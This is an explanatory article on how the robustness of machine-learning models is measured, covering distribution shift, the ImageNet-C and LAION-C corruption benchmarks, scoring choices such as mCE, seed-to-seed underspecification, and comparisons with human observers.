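# How to measure the robustness of AI systems, and where the measurements mislead

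## What a robustness measurement compares

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working when its inputs differ from those its developers trained and tested it on. These differences can be ordinary. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the clinics were poorly lit.

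A robustness measurement has five parts: a model, a reference condition, an altered condition, a rule for what counts as correct, and a score that compares the results in the two conditions.

The reference condition is usually an ordinary test set. Developers divide their data at random, fit the model on one portion (the training data) and hold another portion back (the test data), so that they can check the model on items it has not met. Accuracy is the share of test items the model gets right:

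$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) = y_i\}$$

f is the model, x_i is an input, y_i is its correct label, and the term in the sum is 1 when the model's output f(x_i) matches y_i and 0 otherwise. Error is one minus accuracy. Accuracy and error on unaltered test items are called clean accuracy and clean error.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, but only 600 after someone blurs them. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, and its error rate rises from 10% to 40%. A tester could report a 30-point drop in accuracy, a fourfold increase in errors, or the ratio of blurred to clean accuracy, 0.67, which Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, list as the "robustness score". These measures can rank models differently. A second classifier that falls from 99% to 89% loses only 10 points but makes eleven times as many errors,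 so it ranks above the first by drop in accuracy and below it by increase in errors.

It's easy to say what counts as correct in this example, since a blurred dog is still a dog. It is harder when the alteration could change the right answer. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, which tests whether language models can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They built contradictions automatically by swapping a word for its opposite, so that "I love the Cinderella story" was paired with "I hate the Cinderella story". Three people then checked 100 of the pairs, and at least two of the three agreed on 86% of the labels. On the remaining pairs, a model that departs from the official label may well be right. But those pairs are too few to explain why the system with the best ordinary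 score, 74.2%, got only 15.1% of the antonym pairs right, when guessing would get about 33%.

The same paper introduced the term "stress test" to this line of work, according to *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of the area. Naik and colleagues took the term from systems testing, where engineers push a system beyond its normal capacity to find its weak points. The oldest work they cite for the practice dates from 1967. In machine learning, a stress test is a test set built or chosen to pose a specific difficulty that the ordinary test set lacks. Stress-test error is the share of its items that the model gets wrong.

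None of this yet tells anyone whether a model *is* robust. For that, Freiesleben and Grote argue, one has to name four things: the target that should stay stable, the modifier that changes, the domain (the range of changes under consideration) and the tolerance (how much movement in the target is acceptable). In their notation, a target T is robust to a modifier M when

$$d(T,\; T \mid do(M=m)) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in the domain}$$

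where d measures the change in the target, α is the tolerance, and "do" means that someone sets the modifier to m. If the target is accuracy, the modifier is the camera, the domain is five camera types and the tolerance is two points, then the model is robust when its accuracy stays within two points on every one of the five. Ben Braiek and Khomh use a one-sided version in which only a loss of performance counts against the model, and testers usually want that one.

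### Shifts in the inputs and shifts in the labels

A distribution describes how often each combination of input and label occurs in a source of data. Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and data from a different source are out-of-distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The distribution is the product P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) is how common each input is and P(y | x) is how likely each label is given that input. A distribution shift can change either factor.

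Covariate shift is a change in P(x) alone. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them. The pictures look different, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat". Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives an example from lending, where a change in interest rates or the wider economy can make a person with the same financial record a riskier borrower.

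Under covariate shift, the old labelling rule still holds, so a tester can often reuse labels or ask people to apply the same rule to new items. But under concept shift the rule has changed, so a model that exactly follows the one in its training data will be wrong, and a tester can detect this only by collecting new outcomes.

The two are harder to separate than the formula suggests. A standard measure of concept shift averages the difference between the old and new labelling rules over the new inputs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this measure fails when some new inputs could never have come from the training source. If that source contains no cartoons, it doesn't determine what label a cartoon would have had, so the average can take any value. They instead use optimal transport, a method for matching one distribution to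 another at the least total distance, to pair old inputs with nearby new ones and compare the labels within each pair. The resulting measure can be estimated from samples, but its size depends on how one measures distance between inputs.

### Corruptions, new domains and attacks

Testers alter the conditions in three main ways. A corruption degrades the input without any intent to deceive. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) lists street noise, background chatter and wind as the everyday cases in speech recognition. A new domain is a source of data that the training set did not include. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used in many others. In a deliberate attack, someone picks the change because it causes an error. Freiesleben and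 Grote describe noise, too faint for a person to see, that makes a model label a mole as a malignant tumour. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the system.

These conditions also differ in how a tester gets the data. Software can corrupt an existing test set, so the tester can compare each altered item directly with its original. A tester usually has to collect data from a new domain in the field. Those data have no matching originals, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect harder cases. The strongest attacks are tailored to one model, so the tester has to compute them again for each new model.

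### Average case and worst case

A tester can ask how often a model fails across a range of alterations, or whether any alteration in that range makes it fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the average-case question this way:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[ P_{(x,y)\sim D}\left( f(c(x)) = y \right) \right]$$

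In words: draw a corruption c according to how often it occurs in the world, apply it to test items, record the accuracy, and average over corruptions. The worst-case quantity is robust accuracy, the share of items that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change:

$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\left( f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \right)$$

Here δ is the change to the input and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the threat model allows.

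A model's average accuracy on altered inputs can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy, which is the share of inputs it gets right under every alteration. Suppose a tester alters each of 100 photographs in ten ways. Model A misidentifies each photograph under exactly one of the ten alterations, while model B identifies 90 photographs correctly under all ten and the other ten under none. Both models have an average accuracy of 90%, but worst-case accuracy is 0% for model A and 90% for model B.

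| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over all 1,000 altered photographs | 90% | 90% |
| Photographs read correctly under all ten alterations | 0% | 90% |
| Photographs read correctly under at least nine of the ten | 100% | 90% |

The last row follows *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, in which Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed requiring robustness to most perturbations instead of all of them. They consider the worst case too conservative a measure for many purposes, and think averages let brittle models score too well.

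Which row matters depends mostly on whether someone is choosing the inputs. An attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail, whereas wind noise reaches a speech recogniser whether or not the recogniser can handle it. So an attacker would succeed against Model A on every photograph, while a user in bad weather would find A and B equally good. Random sampling is enough to estimate an average, but finding the worst case requires a search, and a search that misses a harmful alteration makes the model look more robust than it is.

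### Why ordinary test accuracy cannot answer the question

Clean accuracy doesn't measure robustness directly because the ordinary test set contains few or none of the difficult conditions. It is also an unreliable proxy, because two models with the same training and the same test score can differ in how well they cope with blur or a new camera, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

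A pipeline, the full procedure for training and validating a model, is underspecified when it can return many distinct models that do equally well on the test data. The test results then give no reason to prefer one of these models, even if they behave very differently on other data.

To look for this, the group, mostly at Google, trained the same model many times and changed only the random seed, the number that sets the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. The choice of seed is arbitrary, so if it alters a behaviour that matters, the pipeline leaves that behaviour to chance.

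*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes an experiment that used fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the period, with photographs from the ImageNet benchmark. In the 2020 preprint, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A good result on one corruption did not reliably go with a good result on another. D'Amour and Heller illustrated this with a network they picked arbitrarily from the fifty.

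Pixelation lowered the average network's score by 56 points. The random seed explains the scatter of individual networks around that lower average, but not the drop itself. Underspecification therefore does little to explain why image classifiers of that time failed on pixelated images, but it is a good reason to distrust a robustness figure from a single training run, particularly when someone uses it to show that one training method beats another.

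The pattern held outside ordinary photographs. D'Amour and Heller report that when models for diabetic eye disease were tested on a camera type absent from training, their performance varied with the seed more than the ordinary test results suggested. In a model for skin conditions, accuracy on particular skin types varied from seed to seed while overall accuracy stayed stable. The first stress test uses data from a new source, and the second splits a test set into subgroups. The 2020 preprint also describes contrastive stress tests, in which the tester changes one feature of an input and checks whether the output changes.

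Newer systems show the same thing. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model containing a two-billion-parameter language model, training it on 460 hours of audiobook recordings once with each of six seeds. The six runs' word error rates, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong, differed by 0.04 points on held-out audiobook speech. They differed by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a public collection of recordings from volunteers, where the run with the best audiobook score did worst. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect the results in fewer ways than in the ResNet experiment.

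Six runs of one model family is a small sample. A check on a larger version with three seeds gave a smaller gap in the same direction, 0.06 points against 2.66. Training on more data, including harder recordings, also weakened the seed's influence on the error gaps between groups of speakers but did not remove it. The size of the effect depends on the set-up, so a tester cannot take it from someone else's study.

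*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that, in medical imaging, claiming one model outperforms another requires a larger margin. If two seeds of the same model can differ by a statistically significant amount, a significant difference between two different models is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Writing down the claim

D'Amour and Heller call specifying stress tests an important first step for any pipeline that people will use in the real world. In practice, that means writing down, before running anything, the claim to be tested, the conditions it covers and the failure that matters.

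The claim "The eye-disease model is robust" can't be tested until it is made specific, as in "On images that clinic staff take with this camera, in normal clinic lighting, the model misses no more than one in ten patients who need a referral." The specific version defines most of the measurement. The altered condition is a set of images from that camera in those clinics, which someone has to collect. The rule for correctness is a specialist's judgement about referral.

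The score is the share of sick patients the model misses. Overall accuracy would be a bad substitute, because if 5% of patients need a referral, a model that calls everyone healthy is 95% accurate. The sentence still doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the average over all clinics or to each clinic separately. Someone should decide that before the results come in, because afterwards it will be tempting to pick whichever version the model passes.

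The tolerance depends on how serious a failure would be. Freiesleben and Grote would set a much lower tolerance for a clinical model than for a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. The written claim also needs occasional review because conditions change, for example when clinics buy new cameras.

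## Testing on corrupted images and choosing a score

ImageNet-C, the standard test of how image classifiers cope with blur, noise and bad weather, dates from 2019. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich describe how they made it from the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which a classifier has to sort into 1,000 categories. They wrote code for 15 corruptions in four groups:

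- Noise: Gaussian noise (common in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (from bit errors)
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 altered copies of the test set, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the code varies the corruption from image to image, for example by generating different fog for each photograph.

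The test is meant to measure how models handle corruptions they were not trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask anyone who does to say so clearly. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning a method: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

Small technical choices affect the scores. The official images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) applied the corruptions in memory instead in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, and they warn that doing so can change results, especially for fine-grained corruptions. A fair comparison uses the same files for every model.

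### Mean corruption error

Each model now has 75 error rates. The usual summary is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For a model f and a corruption c, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

where E with subscripts s and c is the share of images the model gets wrong at severity s. The mCE is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, scores exactly 100 by definition, and lower is better.

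Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Over the five severities, AlexNet misclassified 92.3% of images with impulse noise, but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. The division puts corruptions on a common scale, but it also gives more weight to those on which AlexNet made fewer errors. A model that makes ten fewer errors per hundred brightness images lowers its mCE by 1.2 points, while the same improvement on impulse noise lowers it by only 0.7. Any baseline could replace AlexNet, even an imaginary one that gets every image wrong, in which case the mCE is the average error. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the AlexNet-weighted mCE and the average error, so readers can see the effect of the weighting.

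A model can lower its mCE just by being better at classifying images in general. The relative corruption error is meant to remove that advantage by counting only the rise in error above the clean error:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE. The two scores gave very different accounts of the progress that image classifiers had made since 2012:

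| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

The mCE fell by almost a quarter from AlexNet to ResNet-50, while the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the gain and that robustness itself had barely changed. Larger networks such as ResNeXt-101 then improved on both scores.

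Relative mCE gives more weight to corruptions that did AlexNet less harm. AlexNet lost 48.8 points of accuracy to impulse noise but only 17.2 to JPEG compression, so each point a model loses to JPEG compression counts almost three times as much. ResNet-50's two worst results were on JPEG compression (132) and elastic stretching (146), both of which had harmed AlexNet relatively little. Its average on the other 13 corruptions is 99.8, about the same as AlexNet's 100. The conclusion that robustness had barely changed still holds, but the same two corruptions are a large part of why the VGG networks scored over 120.

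### Error, drop or share retained

The simpler scores don't need a baseline network. Suppose model A falls from 90% accuracy on clean images to 72% on corrupted ones, and model B falls from 60% to 45%. The table lists these hypothetical models alongside ResNet-50 and AlexNet, whose average accuracies on ImageNet-C are calculated from the published corruption errors.

| Score | Model A | Model B | ResNet-50 | AlexNet |
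|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% | 76.1% | 56.5% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 72% | 45% | 39.0% | 21.1% |
| Stress-test error | 28% | 55% | 61.0% | 78.9% |
| Drop in accuracy (points) | 18 | 15 | 37.1 | 35.4 |
| Share of accuracy retained | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Corrupted error ÷ clean error | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Model A has the lower error and keeps a larger share of its accuracy, but Model B has the smaller drop in accuracy. ResNet-50 and AlexNet show the same pattern. So the claim that robustness had barely changed holds if robustness is measured by the size of the drop. It fails if robustness is measured by the share of accuracy kept, which was about half for ResNet-50 and little more than a third for AlexNet.

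Stress-test error is the right score for choosing a model to use on corrupted images. Someone running a camera in fog wants the fewest mistakes in fog, and A makes about half as many as B. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that B had less accuracy to lose.

The drop in accuracy is useful for planning because it tells people who review a model's output how many extra mistakes to expect per hundred images. In bad weather, they should expect 18 more with A and 15 more with B. The drop is a poor way to compare models of different quality, because a model that is less accurate on clean images has less accuracy to lose. AlexNet's accuracy on clean images was 56.5%, so it could have lost at most 56.5 points, and it lost 48.8 on impulse noise.

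The share retained allows for that limit, and it also works for tasks that aren't scored by accuracy. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the 15 corruptions to pictures in which a model has to find and outline objects, and called this ratio the relative performance under corruption. The ratio can mislead when a model can earn points by guessing. In a test with two equally common answers, a model that falls from 90% to 50% has retained 56% of its accuracy but is doing no better than random guessing.

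A program that answers "dog" to every picture gets a perfect result on both relative scores, because its accuracy doesn't drop and it retains 100% of it. Both scores should therefore be reported with the accuracies used to calculate them. Michaelis and colleagues require anyone who submits a model to report its clean performance, its corrupted performance and the ratio between them, and they rank models by corrupted performance. In their results, a detector called Cascade R-CNN fell from 40.4 on clean images to 20.1 on corrupted ones, and another called RetinaNet fell from 35.6 to 17.8. The ratios are practically equal, at 49.7% and 50.1%, so Cascade R-CNN's lead on corrupted images reflects only its higher clean performance. Effective robustness adjusts for clean performance more carefully, by comparing a model's performance on corrupted images with what its clean accuracy predicts.

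Error and ratio can also rank real models differently. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) tested systems that match points between two pictures, such as the left ear of one cat and the left ear of another. Under difficult conditions, features from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 averaged 60.84% correct and kept 88.00% of their clean performance, while features from the vision model DINOv2 averaged 55.42% and kept 92.25%. Stable Diffusion is the better choice for someone who needs correct matches. DINOv2's higher ratio would matter more to a researcher looking for training methods that make features stable.

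You can't tell from a score's name how a paper calculates it. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), which tests models on microscope images of tissue, defines "relative corruption error" as corrupted error divided by clean error, the last row of the table above. B does better than A on this measure, 1.4 against 2.8. Accurate models do badly on it because their corrupted error is divided by a small clean error.

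All of these scores also hide the answers that change from wrong to right. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that corruption pushes some wrong answers towards the right one while damaging others that were right, and that both effects grow with severity. Model A's 18-point drop could mean that it lost 18 correct answers per hundred images, or that it lost 25 and gained 7 by luck. In the second case, it kept only 65 of its 90 correct answers, which is 72%, not 80%. A tester who has the original images can count the two kinds of change separately without running more tests.

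### What an average over severities hides

Two models can have the same average accuracy over the five severities of blur, and therefore the same corruption error, even though they handle blur differently. One might score 85%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 15% as the blur gets worse, and the other 70%, 65%, 60%, 55% and 50%. Both average 60%, but the first is better on slightly blurred pictures and the second on badly blurred ones.

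*VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images under 133 altered conditions, therefore puts more weight on other numbers: the largest drop in any condition, the share of conditions in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy, and the largest drop at low severity. The last is probably the most useful to ordinary users, who see many more slightly bad pictures than terrible ones.

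Severity numbers also aren't comparable across corruptions. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) used standard measures of image quality to set five severities for each of ten corruptions. They then tested three classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. At severity 5, the classifiers correctly classified 5 to 9% of ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise and 47 to 54% of those with masked patches.

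The five steps can also leave large gaps. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much visual information each ImageNet-C picture had lost, on a scale from 0 (the original) to 1 (nothing recognisable left). Across the nine corruptions they checked, the share of this scale that the images covered ranged from 33% for motion blur and glass blur to 59% for brightness. Almost none of the Gaussian noise images fell in the lower half, so the test barely covered faint noise. When they spread the noise over the whole scale, two networks with nearly equal ImageNet-C accuracy showed a clear difference, and another pair swapped rank.

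Some researchers use only some of the severity levels. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports results only at severity 5, following earlier papers on the same problem. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because corruption that severe often hides the object. Both sets of figures count as ImageNet-C results, but they are not comparable.

Averaging over corruption types involves a similar choice. ImageNet-C gives all 15 corruptions the same weight, however common each one is, and seven of them are kinds of noise or blur. Shen and colleagues found that people did about equally well on four kinds of noise, and about equally well on five kinds of blur, so for people some of these tests are nearly repeats. Equal weights are a reasonable convention for a general comparison, but a tester who knows where a system will be used can choose better ones, for instance by giving heavy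 snow more weight if the system will work in the Arctic.

### Training that resembles the test

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, is one of the most common ways to improve a model's ImageNet-C score. The test's rules require researchers to leave its 15 corruptions out of the augmentation. Mintun and colleagues showed that this isn't enough, because an augmentation with a different name can look much like a test corruption.

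They began with a small experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. They trained several classifiers, each with one type of augmentation, and tested them on motion blur, which none of them had seen. Classifiers trained on shifted or otherwise moved images did much better than one trained on clean images, while those trained on colour changes did no better. The augmentation method overlays several altered copies of a picture, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks like blur.

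To test the idea more widely, they trained on all 512 combinations of nine basic image changes. For each combination, they used a neural network's internal features to measure the distance between the augmented images and each corruption. On 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the model's error was above 0.6, so models trained on images more like the corruption tended to make fewer mistakes. Only a few similar examples were necessary. When they added images with impulse noise to the training data, error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of such images was nearly zero.

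Mintun and colleagues then built a test that did not happen to resemble existing augmentation methods. They created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with standard training performed about as well on the new test, ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"), as on ImageNet-C. They chose the ten corruptions before looking at how any augmentation method performed on them.

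| Training of a ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain over standard training, old test | Gain, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian scored equally well on the old test, ImageNet-C. On the new test, Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its advantage. It adds noise to square patches of the training images, which resembles the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C. AugMix, which combines a wider range of changes, kept more than half of its advantage. The old scores therefore overstated both methods' robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, and overstated Patch Gaussian's much more.

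The standard network's error suggests that the new test is not simply harder, as do the errors of five other models that don't rely mainly on augmentation. Those five models' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, with no consistent increase. But the new test is also a small sample. Without two of its ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored 57.3% and 57.2%, nearly the same as the 57.4% for standard training.

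Careful authors used to list any overlap between their training and the test corruptions. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), for example, names contrast, brightness and sharpness as changes that its training shared with ImageNet-C. Such a list misses changes that look alike but have different names, such as shifted copies and motion blur. Mintun and colleagues recommend developing a method on one set of corruptions and using a dissimilar set for the final test. The four spare corruptions of ImageNet-C are too similar to the other 15 to serve as that final set. Some researchers now routinely use several corruption sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) gives the mCE on ImageNet-C, on ImageNet-C̄ and on a set of 12 corruptions that imitate effects in three-dimensional scenes.

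### LAION-C and models trained on the web

Many vision models now train on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, and it is much harder to know what those pictures contain than to read an augmentation recipe. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that such models have already seen most of what ImageNet-C contains. Blur and compression damage were new to models trained only on ImageNet, a curated collection of mostly clear photographs, but the web is full of blurred, grainy, foggy and over-compressed pictures. A web-trained model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it can handle unfamiliar damage, or only because it has trained on similar pictures. The mixing experiment by Mintun and colleagues makes the second explanation more plausible, since even a very small share of similar pictures lowered the error.

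But exposure doesn't guarantee a good score. *BATCLIP* (2024) found that CLIP, which also learned from web images, lost much of its accuracy as severity rose, with average accuracy as low as 35.79% on ImageNet-C and a similar test with smaller pictures. Researchers still use ImageNet-C to test new models. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large general-purpose vision model, reports the best ImageNet-C result in its comparison. The test can still show whether a model copes with noise and blur, but it can't show how a web-trained model would cope with something new.

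For that purpose Li and colleagues designed six distortions that they thought very unlikely to occur even on the web:

- Mosaic: small pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the image.
- Glitched: horizontal strips slide sideways and the colour channels move apart.
- Vertical lines: short line segments in the average local colour redraw the image.
- Geometric shapes: between 150 and 1,000 squares, circles and stars lie over the image.
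- Stickers: between 100 and 1,200 small patches from other photographs lie over the image.
- Luminance checkerboard: the squares of a grid become alternately lighter and darker.

They applied these at five severities to 273 photographs in each of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, boat and chair, for a total of 131,040 images. They chose the severities so that accuracy would range from nearly perfect to chance level, which is 6.25% with 16 categories. They also removed photographs that showed objects from two categories. The score is plain accuracy, averaged over distortions and severities, and the formula doesn't use AlexNet.

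The group tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, on a subset of the images. They also tested people. Nineteen students sat in a dark booth, looked at each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, for a total of 11,400 answers. A selection of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Distortion | EVA (giant) | EVA-02 (large) | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best human | Average human |
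|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
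| All six | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

These figures should be compared with accuracy on clean images sorted into the same 16 categories, not with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, which comes from a choice among 1,000. One large vision transformer scores 88.6% on the full ImageNet task but 99.8% on clean images with only 16 categories. It averaged 57.3% on LAION-C, so its drop is about 42 points, not 31.

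A very low score could also mean that the distortions leave nothing in the picture to recognise. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the same transformer on more than 336,000 images with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so the images contain enough information for a much better score. The experiment also shows how much training on a test's distortions can inflate a model's score. The average over the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on clean images stayed above 99%.

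### Are the new distortions really new?

Li and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. In one, they searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web pictures with captions, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found matching images. This is good evidence that web data contains ImageNet-C's corruptions, but it doesn't show whether LAION-C's are absent.

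LAION-C was also harder than a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories. The better models bunched together near the top on ImageNet-C, while their scores on LAION-C were lower and further apart. But the lower scores don't show that the distortions were new to the models. At the highest severity, the stickers hide about 92% of the object and the shapes about 93%, which would make recognition difficult even for a model trained on many such images.

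The third comparison uses the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which measures how much two collections of images differ in the features a trained network extracts from them. The FID from LAION images was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is the most direct of the three comparisons because it doesn't depend on whether models succeed, but it compares whole collections. A web collection could be far from LAION-C on average and still contain a few thousand mosaics, and the experiments with impulse noise suggest that a few similar images can be enough. The evidence makes it likely that LAION-C is newer to these models than ImageNet-C, but it doesn't rule out that they were trained on some of its distortions.

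### Comparing models with people

A human baseline shows whether an error is due to the model or the image. A model's failure is less worrying if people can't recognise the object either. On LAION-C, the best models beat the best human score by a wide margin on luminance, shapes and stickers, and roughly matched it on mosaics, vertical lines and glitches. Li and colleagues describe this as a reversal, because earlier studies had found people far ahead.

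The "best human" column combines the top scorers from several small groups, because each student saw only two of the six distortions. This makes it a demanding standard, so the models' lead over it on three distortions is more notable.

How the models get there is another matter. The group suspects that they use scraps of background still visible between the stickers, which would help with a boat on water but not with a boat in a garage. The pattern of mistakes fits with this. Error consistency, written κ, measures whether two observers fail on the same images:

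$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 60% of the time would agree on 52% of images by chance. If they agree on 70%, κ is 0.375. On LAION-C, κ between people and models was at most about 0.45, so even the models with human-level accuracy fail on largely different images than people do.

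Shen and colleagues had reached the opposite result a year earlier. They showed corrupted images to 7,718 people online for a fifth of a second each, collected about 70,000 answers, and compared them with those of 21 networks on 14 ordinary corruptions. No network matched human accuracy over the full range of damage, and the gap was widest for blur. With Gaussian noise, the three best networks became more accurate than people only after the noise had removed more than 85% of the visual information.

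Viewing time can't explain the disagreement, because the students in the LAION-C experiment had longer to look and did worse against the models. The type of distortion probably explains more. Models clearly won on LAION-C when shapes or stickers covered most of the picture or the lighting was strange, whereas Shen's group tested mainly noise and blur. The studies also used different sets of models. Anyone claiming that vision models are "more robust than humans" therefore needs to specify the corruption and its severity. Shen's group also warns that a single ratio of model to human performance can't show that a model beats people at some severities and loses to them at others, and proposes separate scores for how far a model falls short of people and how far it exceeds them.

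### Whether artificial distortions predict anything useful

Li and colleagues deliberately made the distortions in LAION-C unrealistic. They argue that any realistic corruption is probably on the web already, so a test that is new to the model has to be artificial. They present LAION-C as a proxy for unforeseen challenges. They also chose the distortions to test abilities that matter elsewhere: recognising a whole from misleading parts (mosaics and stickers), completing a partly hidden object (shapes) and adjusting to local changes in light (the checkerboard).

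This argument is sensible, but to confirm it someone would have to show that models with better LAION-C scores also do better under some unexpected real-world condition. There is some evidence of this kind for the older test, ImageNet-C. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) found that methods that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on photographs with real blur. Mintun and colleagues suspect that such transfer happens when the artificial corruption looks like the real one. They advise looking for artificial corruptions as similar as possible to real ones, which is nearly the reverse of the LAION-C design. If they are right, a model's good score on mosaics is only weak evidence that it will handle real fog well.

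The two tests overlap in what they measure. Among 40 models that scored 60% or more on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so the tests put about 83% of model pairs in the same order. For the remaining pairs, which model looks more robust depends on the test. A tester who knows that a camera will face fog should test on images with fog, preferably real fog, and can leave out mosaics. LAION-C is more useful for comparing general-purpose models when nobody can list the conditions they will face.

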